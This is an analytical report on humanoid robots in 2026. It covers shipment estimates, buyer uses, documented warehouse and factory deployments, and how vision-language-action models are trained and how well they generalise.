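Some news reports have confused the two. For example, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that China "shipped" the 19,000, which would leave foreign makers with more than a fifth of the market.

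The difference between the two shares is a rough measure of exports. Assuming that Chinese customers bought almost no humanoids from foreign companies, Chinese makers sold about 4,000 abroad in six months according to IDC's figures, or closer to 2,300 according to Smart Analytics Global's.

One of IDC's published market shares does not fit this explanation well. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives AgiBot more than 45% of the Chinese market, which would be at least 8,550 robots, nearly all of its worldwide shipments. Either AgiBot exported hardly any robots in those months, or someone divided its worldwide shipments by the size of the Chinese market.

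Exporting robots to the United States may become harder. New US rules generally stop new models of foreign-built advanced robots from getting the radio-equipment authorization they need for import or sale, though already authorized models can stay on the market.

### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 is the most detailed. Applying its percentages to a total of 22,000 gives these approximate numbers:

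| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data production | more than 60% | more than 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, including shops | about 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Many of the robots used in entertainment are rented. In China, organisers hire humanoids for shows and events, and AgiBot's X2 is common in this market. Research users include universities, and IDC says that vocational colleges and schools have started buying robots to teach AI.

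"Data production" means using robots to record examples from which other robots can learn. Chinese public bodies have set up centres for this purpose, and IDC says they are still an important destination for new robots. English-language reports sometimes call them "government data centers", but they are not server facilities. Leju's Kuavo robots work in several of the centres.

These purchases affect how strongly the shipment totals support the rapid-conversion claim. Buyers of robots that record training data are paying to help develop future robots, which they hope will do the work. The sales are evidence that governments and companies expect humanoids to become useful, but only weak evidence that humanoids already save labour.

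IDC's split is similar to Counterpoint's. Research and education, performance, and government data collection together made up 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. Shipments for these uses still rose, to about 17,000 robots, more than in all of 2025. Shipments for other uses grew faster, from about 2,900 robots in 2025 to about 7,700 in the first half of 2026. This is the best sign in the figures that demand is spreading, though the 7,700 include robots used as shop guides, tourist attractions and home toys, as well as those in factories and warehouses.

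Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. In Counterpoint's table, guidance, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. The two could agree if Smart Analytics Global counts paid performances and event rentals as commercial, but its comments on Unitree group performance with research and education, in contrast to AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers. IDC and Counterpoint broadly agree with each other, so their estimate is safer. TechRepublic used the 70% figure to report that factories had "finally put bipedal bots to work", which goes too far even if the figure is right, since it also covers commercial customers and robots on wheels.

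### The third quarter

Shipments kept growing after June. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped between July and September, bringing the total for the first nine months of 2026 to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third-quarter figure is about 45% above the average for the previous two quarters.

Most of the increase came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, as 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) also reports. A single order can noticeably raise such figures. Since 24 September, more than 300 AgiBot robots have performed and guided visitors at the Chimelong theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, a number equal to about 2% of the quarter's shipments.

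In August, Counterpoint expected both service and industrial pilots to grow into larger deployments in the second half of the year. In the third quarter, this forecast held for services. A robot needs much less skill to be useful as a shop guide or performer than as a warehouse worker, because it doesn't have to handle thousands of different goods and can pause without delaying an order.

### How the warehouse share compares

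The 1,100 humanoids that went to warehousing and logistics are a very small addition to the robots already there. Amazon's fleet of mostly wheeled carriers, now above a million, grew by 1,100 every two and a half days, on average, between 2022 and mid-2025. Using the committee's implied total of 41,000 humanoids would hardly change this comparison, since 5% of that is about 2,100. According to 张, IDC identified six main uses for humanoids in 2025, and warehousing was the only one in which specialised vehicles still dominated.

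Carriers and humanoids do different jobs, however, so a fairer comparison is with the few thousand robot arms Amazon has accumulated over many years. Shipping 1,100 humanoids in six months is quick by that standard. But Amazon's arms already do regular work, whereas a newly shipped humanoid may be in a pilot or waiting for its customer to accept it.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18%.

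## What work have humanoids done in live warehouses and factories?

Humanoids have done regular work at a small number of warehouses and factories, mostly picking up totes, metal parts or parcels and putting them down close by. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only the low thousands are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

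The output figures for the best-known sites come from the robots' makers or their customers, and both want the projects to look successful. Customers tend to be more cautious. BMW and the industrial supplier Schaeffler have each described a smaller project than the robot's maker did.

### Digit at GXO

Digit, a two-legged humanoid from Agility Robotics in Oregon, has the longest record of paid warehouse work. It works at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. A trial there in late 2023 led to a multi-year robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contract in June 2024, which GXO (2024) called the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids.

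Wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, Agility's humanoid, which lifts them off and puts them on a conveyor. Agility's software coordinates the handover. Digit has also stacked totes on the floor. Agility has so far kept its robots in safeguarded workcells, away from employees, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes in commercial deployment, but did not give the number of robots, their working hours or their speed (*Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*, November 2025). Agility's October 2026 investor slides list three robots at GXO.

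These figures give a low average rate. About 365 weekdays passed between the June 2024 contract and the announcement, so Digit moved roughly 275 totes per weekday, or about 90 per robot if there were three robots throughout. A person moving one tote a minute would move 275 in under five hours. The average includes the first months, when Agility was probably still setting up the system, and any days when the robots did not run, so Digit's speed while working must be higher. Neither company has published that speed.

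In October 2026, eleven months after Agility's announcement, GXO announced two more sites and gave the same total of more than 100,000. At the earlier average rate, the total would have passed 165,000 by then, so either the robots had slowed down or the figure was out of date.

Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means Digit mishandles 2% of totes, there would be five or six errors on an average day. "On-task" presumably excludes time when a robot is charging, stopped or under repair, so the figure does not measure Digit's availability, the share of scheduled time it can work.

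GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years. That admission is more informative than the tote count, because GXO would rather report a success. Even so, GXO has chosen to continue after seeing all the data from Georgia. The new sites, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, will start in early 2027 with the current model, Digit 4, and switch to Digit 5 when Agility begins selling it. The companies have not disclosed how many robots they plan to use, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026).

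### Agility's other customers

Agility's other projects are small or have not started:

| Customer | Stage | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffler, US plants | Working | 3 according to Schaeffler, 8 according to Agility |
| Toyota, Canada | Paid contract after a pilot | 7 contracted, 3 being deployed in April 2026 |
| Mercado Libre, Texas | Agreement signed | Not disclosed |
| AGCO (farm machinery) | Pilot expected in 2027 | Not disclosed |
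| Amazon | Tests announced in 2023 | Not disclosed |

Schaeffler gave its figure in December 2025 and again in July 2026. Agility's slides are from October, so Schaeffler may have added five robots in between, or Agility may be counting robots that Schaeffler has ordered but not yet put to work.

Agility often cites nine customer facilities and more than 65,000 operating hours. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* describes the nine as "deployment commitments", which can include sites without a working robot. The hours cover all of Agility's commercial work and customer programmes, and equal about 31 robots working 40 hours a week for a year. GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota together have nine to fourteen robots working or being deployed. Many of the hours therefore probably come from trials, earlier robots or long shifts.

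Revenue is a better measure of paid use because Agility reports it in filings with the US stock-market regulator. In the first half of 2026, Agility's revenue from all its customers was $174,362, and it sold no robots. Nine American warehouse workers on median pay earn about that much in six months. Some customers may pay a reduced price during early projects, but the amount still suggests that Agility's humanoids do roughly as much paid work as one small team.

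Agility has built about ten Digit 5 robots so far and reports more than $300 million in committed orders for them. GeekWire found in filings that the whole amount comes from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility. It also receives warrants (rights to buy shares) that take effect as it deploys the robots, so it has a reason to deploy them beyond the work they do.

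### Figure 02 at BMW

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best-documented factory site. In 2025, Figure's two-legged robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins there and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them together. It had to place the parts within 5 millimetres of the right position.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded 90,000 parts and helped build 30,000 cars. BMW Group later published the same totals, which makes them more credible, though both companies may have taken them from the same log. The car and part counts are not independent, since the robot loaded three parts per cycle and 30,000 times three is 90,000.

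Figure's project at BMW used two robots in total, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at any given time, practising outside production hours. It moved into live production around March, still alone and on the same task.

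The totals make it possible to calculate an average speed:

- 90,000 parts ÷ 1,250 hours = 72 parts an hour
- 72 parts ÷ 3 parts per cycle = 24 cycles an hour
- 3,600 seconds ÷ 24 cycles = 150 seconds per cycle

The job at BMW required the robot to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. At that pace, it would have completed about 43 cycles and loaded 129 parts an hour. It actually averaged 56% of that rate.

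The robot was not necessarily slow. It may have met the 84 seconds whenever it was working and spent the rest of the time waiting for parts, for the welding arms or for a person to restart it. The line may also have stopped often. In late 2024 Figure said the robot could make up to 1,000 placements a day, according to BimmerLife (2024), which suggests a peak somewhat higher than the 2025 average of 720 in a ten-hour shift.

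Figure's report gives an 84-second cycle as a requirement, 99% accuracy as a target, and zero interventions per shift as a goal. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure released no data on how well the robots met any of them. Even so, the 84-second cycle is often quoted as an achievement. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*, for example, repeats a claim that Figure reported an 84-second cycle and more than 99% accuracy.

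It is also unclear how dependable the robot was, because the share of scheduled time it worked depends on when the count of its 1,250 running hours began. BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday within ten months, which would be about 2,170 hours. If the count covers that whole period, the robot ran about 58% of the time. But Figure also refers to six months of daily running after an earlier period of testing. If the count covers only those six months, or about 1,300 hours of shifts, the robot ran 96% of the time.

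BMW says that the move from the laboratory to production went faster than it expected, and that the robots were soon performing laboratory-trained movements reliably in shift work. This supports one part of the rapid-conversion claim. But BMW chose a favourable site, a body shop that was already highly automated and whose staff were used to new machines.

### What BMW did next

Figure has retired Figure 02, and its successor, Figure 03, is now at Spartanburg for a harder job called sequencing. Sequencing means arranging parts in the order the cars arrive, which is necessary when an assembly line builds different versions of a car. The robot has to pick thin-walled parts out of containers where they may have shifted or turned, place each one in the right slot, and pull a heavy cart along the line. It does this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images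 and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration and gives no output, speed or success rate. BMW Group (2026) also wrote in June that Figure "demonstrates" the robots at the plant while their development continues. Figure 03 is therefore at an earlier stage than Figure 02 was a year before, but its job would be much more useful if it works.

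BMW is trying a wheeled humanoid, AEON, in battery assembly and component manufacturing at its Leipzig plant. The robot comes from Hexagon, a Swedish-based technology group and long-standing BMW partner, which presented it in June 2025. BMW planned about a year of checks before the pilot, which was due to start in summer 2026. It assessed the robot on paper and in the laboratory, ran a first test at the plant in December 2025, and planned a second for April 2026.

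Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus humanoids were not yet doing material work in its factories.

### Robotera at China Post

The largest reported group of humanoids doing one logistics job at one site is in Hangzhou, China. China Post uses 45 M7 robots from the Chinese maker Robotera there to feed small packages into the sorting system, according to Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026). Tests began in early September 2026 at 1,200 items an hour, and the rate had passed 1,500 by late November.

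Robotera's machines also work at eleven postal sites in eight cities in Guangdong province. The company calls them humanoids in the title of its press release, Robotera (2026), but the M7 is only an upper body that can be mounted on wheels or legs. Robotera also sells full robots of both types, the full-size L7 on legs and the Q5 on wheels. It is unclear from accounts of the Hangzhou site which kind of base the 45 robots there have, though feeding parcels at a fixed station would not require walking.

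Amazon's fixed Robin arms already do much the same job, so a robot does not need to look like a person to do it. The M7's advantage would have to come from its hands. Customers can fit a five-fingered hand for fragile or jumbled items, or a simple gripper for sorting regular ones quickly.

China Post's centre in Guangzhou, in Guangdong, gives a sense of how many such robots a large site would need. It handles about 6.5 million items a day, and its robots can process up to 1,200 parcels an hour, according to Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026). If 1,200 is the rate for one robot, the number of robots needed is

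*N* = *V* / (*r* × *h*)

where *V* is the number of items a day, *r* is the number of items a robot handles in an hour, and *h* is the number of hours it works each day. A robot working around the clock would handle 28,800 items, so the centre would need about 230 robots. Shorter hours or a lower average speed raise the number quickly:

| Working hours a day | Robots needed at 1,200 items an hour | Robots needed at 600 items an hour |
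|---|---|---|
| 24 | 230 | 450 |
| 16 | 340 | 680 |
| 8 | 680 | 1,350 |

On the busiest days, when the centre handles more than 10 million items, it would need about 350 robots even if they worked at full speed without a pause. It would need more in practice, because parcels do not arrive evenly through the day.

All of this depends on whether 1,200 items an hour is the rate for each robot or station, or for all 45 robots in Hangzhou together. Gasgoo attributes it to "the system", which could mean all 45. That is unlikely, because each robot would then handle only 27 items an hour, taking more than two minutes over each, and would hardly be worth installing. The Guangzhou centre would need about 10,000 of them. The same figure is also reported for both cities, as one would expect of a rate per robot or station. But one parcel every three seconds is a demanding pace, and Xinhua's "up to" suggests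 that 1,200 is a maximum, not an average over a shift.

The 230 robots would also do only one step. Xinhua describes their task as loading packages and spotting irregular ones, although it calls this sorting in the headline. People or other machines would still have to unload the trucks, move the sorted mail and load it again.

The sources are less independent than they look, since Xinhua is China's state news agency and China Post is a state company. China Post's confirmation, reported in *ChinaPost confirms longest running, large-scale humanoid robot deployment* (Henry-Fellows, 2026), makes it more likely that the robots are in regular use, but it doesn't establish how fast they work.

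### UBTECH's 30 to 50%

Few humanoid projects include a comparison with human workers. One exception is UBTECH's Walker S2, a full-size robot from China that achieves 30 to 50% of human productivity on selected tasks, according to the Financial Times (cited in Shimel, *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, 2026).

At that level, a robot needs between 2 hours and 3 hours 20 minutes to do what a worker does in one hour (a "human-equivalent hour"). Longer shifts could make up for much of this, since a robot that worked 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in six to ten hours. But the "selected tasks" are probably those that suit the robot best, and it is unclear whether the percentage measures only speed or also allows for mistakes and stoppages.

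UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size robots in 2025. Based on this range, they would replace the output of roughly 320 to 540 workers if every robot did suitable work for the same hours as a person. The true figure must be lower, because some robots are in training centres or pilots.

Other Chinese results look better but come from short trials. In one eight-hour trial, PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the cycle for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9, according to Nexithon Technologies. At that speed, 2,283 tasks would take just over eight hours, so the robot hardly paused. Statistically, a clean run of that length is still compatible with an error rate of about one in 760, or about three errors per shift. A single shift is also far too short to show how often the robot breaks down.

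### The Korean trials and GXO's agreement with Apptronik

CJ Logistics tested two of Robotis's AI Workers in April 2026, before it placed the robot in the warehouse that serves Olive Young. 설 reports that CJ wants the robots to handle unfamiliar products, using five-fingered hands and a model that the AI company RealWorld is helping to develop. Lotte's trial of the two-legged Igris-C is part of a government-funded research project with three universities, and the partners are still discussing whether to put the robot to work. Neither company has given output figures.

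GXO's agreement with Apptronik, for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids, is much bigger but even further from putting robots into regular work. It is a letter of intent, which states what the companies hope to do and usually lets either withdraw. No minimum number of robots is publicly known.

The 2027 trials will test Apollo at picking, moving cases and totes, packing, and sorting in working warehouses. Because the companies will judge each use separately, the robot could pass at moving totes and fail at picking. If it meets the targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News. The companies have not published the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

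The two companies have worked together since 2024 and have evaluated Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's site. Even if the first deployment under the agreement happens on schedule, it will come more than two years after that work began. Digit went from its first trial at GXO to a paid contract in well under a year, but almost three years after that trial, Agility still listed only three robots there. Amazon's Hercules carriers spread much faster, but they replaced an earlier carrier in a system Amazon had already used for years.

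GXO also has a RaaS agreement with a third humanoid maker, Reflex Robotics. Trying several suppliers is sensible for a company that doesn't know which robot will be best, or whether any will pay off.

### What the reports omit

The published results leave out most of what a buyer would need to know:

| Project | Output | Running hours | Interventions | Availability | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
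| Digit at GXO | 100,000 totes | – | – | – | – |
| Figure 02 at BMW | 90,000 parts | 1,250 | Goal only | – | – |
| M7 at China Post, Hangzhou | 1,500 items an hour | – | – | – | – |
| Walker S2 | – | – | – | – | 30–50% of human productivity |

An intervention is any occasion on which a person must help, correct or restart a robot. Figure says it logged every intervention at BMW, but it has not published the number. The reports on GXO and China Post omit how often people helped, whether on the spot or remotely. Amazon's researchers published enough about their picking robot Vulcan for outsiders to adjust its success rate to account for requests it declined, but outsiders cannot do this for the humanoids at any of these sites.

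Even at BMW, where a human baseline should be easy to measure, neither company has compared the robot with the people who loaded the welding fixture before it. Those workers presumably kept up with the 84-second cycle.

These omissions matter because they affect one another. The amount of labour a robot saves, as a share of one worker, is roughly

*s* × *a* − *p*

where *s* is its speed compared with a person's, *a* is its availability, and *p* is the share of a person's time spent helping it. Suppose a robot works at 40% of human speed, the middle of UBTECH's range, and is available 80% of the time. If a person spends six minutes an hour on it, it saves 22% of a worker, and the customer needs four or five robots to free one person. If it takes up 20 minutes an hour, it saves no labour at all.

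## How do robots learn tasks, and how far does the learning carry over?

Most humanoids at customers' sites do a single task. To make robots general-purpose, developers need a cheap way to teach them new tasks, and many hope that vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as the one that controls Figure 03 at BMW, will make this possible. These models work well with unfamiliar rooms and objects but less well when a task requires unfamiliar movements. In Physical Intelligence's 2026 tests, robots often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from their training, and 60–80% of the time on new ones.

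### From camera image to movement

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one of these models in detail. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and controls robot arms on fixed or wheeled bases. It turns an instruction such as "peel vegetables" into movement in four steps:

1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. The model also receives images from the previous few seconds.
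2. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters converts the images and the instruction into an internal code. Google had already trained this network on images and text, so it could recognise a vegetable peeler before it ever controlled a robot.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses this code to produce an "action chunk", a series of 50 target positions for the joints. On most of the robots, a chunk covers one second.
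4. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target in turn. After 15 or 25 targets, the model replaces the rest with a new chunk based on fresh images.

Each chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute on a data-centre chip, during which the robot keeps following the previous chunk.

A two-legged robot could fall over while waiting for the next chunk. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a common solution, tested on Unitree's small G1 humanoid. The VLA plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement, with joint angles for the arms and hands but only a speed and direction for the lower body. A separate, faster controller turns this plan into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. Balancing makes the VLA's job harder even when the robot is standing at a table, because each small shift of the legs moves the cameras and hands.

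### Learning from demonstrations

The rule by which a robot chooses its movements is its policy. For a VLA, it has the form

π(*A* | *O*, *C*)

which is the probability of choosing action chunk *A*, given the recent observations *O* (images and joint angles) and the context *C* (the instruction and any other guidance). The training data come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot through a task while it records what its cameras and joints register. Imitation learning then adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises the average of log π(*A* | *O*, *C*) over all the recordings.

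Flow matching trains the action expert to turn random noise into one complete, plausible movement. This avoids the problem with predicting the average recorded movement, which fails whenever there are two good options. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would go straight into the cup.

In each training step, the program takes a recorded chunk *A*, generates random noise *N* of the same size, and picks a number τ between 0 and 1. It then mixes the two:

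*X* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*N*

From this mixture, the network has to predict *V*, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. The correct answer is *A* − *N*, so the training loss is the squared error

*L* = ‖*V*(*X*, τ, *O*, *C*) − (*A* − *N*)‖²

averaged over many recordings and many draws of the noise.

Suppose a demonstrator turned one joint by 10°, the noise is −2° and τ is 0.25. The mixture is then 1°, and the correct answer is 12. If the network predicts 11, the loss is 1, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

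When the robot is working, it has no recorded movement to aim for, so π0.7 starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in five equal steps. If it started at −2° and predicted 12 each time, each step would add a fifth of that, moving the target to 0.4°, 2.8°, 5.2°, 7.6° and 10°. Different noise may send the arm around the other side of the cup, but not into the cup. Minimising this loss only approximately maximises the log-probability above.

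Physical Intelligence also prevents the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language network during training. That network instead learns from a simplified version of the movements, written as a sequence of symbols like text, which makes its training more stable.

### Learning from corrections and practice

Demonstrations rarely show a robot how to recover from its own mistakes, and a robot that copies people working by remote control also copies their hesitations.

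*π∗0.6* (2025) presents RECAP, a method that also uses the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who take over when something goes wrong. *ExToken* (2026) explains that RECAP first trains a "value function", a network that estimates how well an attempt is going. RECAP then calculates the "advantage" of each movement, meaning how much better it turned out than the value function predicted.

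For example, suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 60 more seconds to finish folding a box. The next movement takes 2 seconds, and the prediction falls to 50. The advantage is

60 − (2 + 50) = 8 seconds

RECAP labels a movement good if its advantage is above a threshold and bad otherwise. The VLA then learns to imitate all the movements, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. In use, the operator sets the label to "good". The robot can then collect more attempts with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

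For π0.7, Ai and colleagues used more detailed labels. Each recording is labelled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. When they use the model, they ask it for quality 5, no mistakes, and a time that only the fastest 15% of recordings achieved. They also trained π0.7 on the attempts π∗0.6 made during practice. As a result, one general model matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6 at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more boxes and more of the difficult laundry per hour. When they left out either the labels or the practice attempts, the model did worse on all of these tasks.

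Practice on a physical robot is slow, but developers can pool what many robots have learned in one model and copy that model to any number of other robots, which matters for the rapid-conversion claim.

A person can also teach π0.7 by talking to it. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when told to, but it could when someone gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues used these spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions instead. With this model, the robot did about as well on five unfamiliar tasks as it did with a live coach, and nobody had to record new movements. The method mainly teaches new sequences of steps, because the robot must already be able to do each one.

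In March 2026, a month before it released π0.7, Physical Intelligence published a faster way for robots to learn precise movements through practice. In October it began a trial service that lets other companies upload their own recordings, adapt the latest models and run them over the internet. Customers can therefore get a new model quickly, but they may still need to record examples at their own sites.

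### New rooms, robots and tasks

VLAs have become fairly good at working in unfamiliar rooms. *π0.5* (2025) reported that its model, trained on recordings from about 100 places, did roughly as well in new homes as a model that had trained in those homes. Ai and colleagues tested its successor, π0.7, in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms. Across 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each, it followed far more instructions correctly than the earlier models.

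They also tested whether the robot was following instructions or just doing what people usually do in such a scene. In the training data, robots always put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. When told to do the opposite, the earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. A warehouse robot also needs to follow such changes, because a bin that held returns yesterday may hold new orders today.

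Transfer to a new robot is harder, because a longer or heavier arm may need a different technique. Ai and colleagues had recordings of smaller, lighter arms folding laundry, but none of their large UR5e industrial arms doing so. π0.7 still folded a T-shirt with the large arms in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the human operators of the small robot had gripped it at an angle.

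For comparison, ten very experienced operators drove the same arms by remote control. They had never used the arms to fold shirts and were not allowed to practise, but they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The paper gives three trials per operator, or 30 in total, but 24 successes out of 30 would be 80% and 25 would be 83%, so one of the numbers must be slightly wrong. With so few trials, the operators' true success rate could be from about 60% to 90%. The result also compares the model with people on their first try through an awkward remote control, not with people folding shirts by hand.

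On completely new tasks, or new combinations of task and robot, π0.7 succeeded 60–80% of the time. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure these tasks were new, because their dataset is so large that it may contain similar movements under other names. If the robot was recombining movements from the data, these rates might not hold for a task unlike anything in it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it is the company's first model to control an entire humanoid, including the legs. Google DeepMind tested it on Apollo 2, a humanoid that Apptronik uses to collect data, and on a pair of fixed arms. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the company's success rates:

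| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76% |
| | from a table | 68% |
| | from the floor | 46% |
| Apollo 2 with 22-joint hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Use a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Fixed arms with two-finger grippers | Insert a part precisely | 90% |
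| | Put together sets of tools | 79% |
| | Pick up and place various objects | 74% |

Google DeepMind did not publish the number of trials with these figures, but all five results for the 22-joint hands are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per task. If so, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could be from about 18% to 57%, and the differences among the four lowest results could easily be chance. The gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is too large to be chance. A robot can unscrew a bulb with a sloppy grip, but to screw one in, it must keep the bulb aligned with the socket while turning it.

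Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the delicate work the model makes possible, but according to these figures the model failed at this task about two times in three.

Parada also reports that a smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives results for two robots that the model had not encountered before. With more hours of training data, success rose from 7% to 53% on one and from 24% to 76% on the other. The previous version reached only 7% and 33%, so progress has been fast. But the new version still fails about half the time on the first robot and a quarter of the time on the second, so it has not yet learned the job on either. The card also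 lists new kinds of task as a limitation.

The developers measured all these success rates themselves, on tasks they chose. A shared benchmark would be a better check, but an engineer in the field quoted by Utomo says that nearly every model now scores about 95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and that most companies use their own tests. Of the five developers whose published results Utomo compared, only Google DeepMind gave an absolute success rate for each task at launch, while Figure, Tesla and Unitree gave none. Utomo's employer sells customer-service software and uses the comparison to promote its own testing method, but it has no obvious interest in which robot looks best.

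### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written. No similar body of data exists for robots, and roboticists disagree about how much this matters. In 2025, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading nonstop at 240 words a minute, a person would get through about 13 trillion words in that time.

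*ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, that trained on more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of real-world recordings. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, so the gap would still be almost 9,000-fold.

Teleoperation alone is unlikely to close the gap. The ten operators in the shirt-folding test were in the top 2% of Physical Intelligence's operators by experience, which implies that the company has had at least 500. The ten had averaged 375 hours each. If there were about 500 operators in total, together they had recorded fewer than 190,000 hours.

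However, an hour of reading is not really comparable to an hour of robot work, because a robot doesn't need to know history or law to pack boxes, and a VLA starts from a network already trained on web data. The 100,000-year figure is more useful for illustrating how little robot data exists than as a target.

The content of the recordings also matters, and Ai and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their demonstrations, with and without labels for quality and speed. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse demonstrations, but the extra data could make models without labels worse. They also removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, which made the model much worse at new tasks than removing a random 20% did. This supports Parada's argument that exposure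 to many tasks makes a robot more robust, and suggests that a million hours of one movement may teach a model less than a few thousand hours of varied work.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Amazon's parcel-sorting arm Robin, for example, had handled 3 billion parcels by 2024. At four seconds each, that would amount to more than 3 million hours of work, over 30 times Xiaomi's total. The records helped Amazon reduce Robin's failures, but they all show a suction arm lifting parcels, so they would be little help in teaching a robot to tie a bag.

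#### Human video and touch

Video of people at work is far more plentiful and varied than recordings of robots. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn robot tasks from human video emerges as vision-language-action models (VLAs) grow in scale. Ai and colleagues included first-person video in π0.7's training. Their own robot recordings did not include the air-fryer task, but people in the videos used similar appliances, which may partly explain why the robot could learn the task from spoken instructions.

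Rodney Brooks thinks this approach will fail for skilled handwork. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that video leaves out the sense of touch. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether the object is starting to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and people with numb fingertips struggle with simple jobs such as striking a match.

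The evidence on touch is mixed. Google DeepMind's results fit Brooks's argument, since the robot did well at loosening a bulb but badly at the version of the task that needs careful control of force. However, π0.7 can peel vegetables, fold shirts and make espresso with two-jaw grippers, using only camera images and joint positions, so robots can evidently do a good deal of useful handling without touch sensors. But Brooks's claim is about human-level dexterity, and none of these results comes close to disproving it.

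#### Simulation and Tesla's practice fleet

Simulation lets a robot practise without wearing out or breaking anything. It has worked best for walking and balance, because the contact between a foot and a hard floor is fairly easy to model. Warehouses contain many plastic bags, cloth items and loosely packed shelves, which are much harder to simulate accurately.

Tesla's cars record driving data for its self-driving software, but the company has no comparable fleet of robots at work. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus humanoids and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". The training will combine observation, demonstrations, video and reinforcement learning, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

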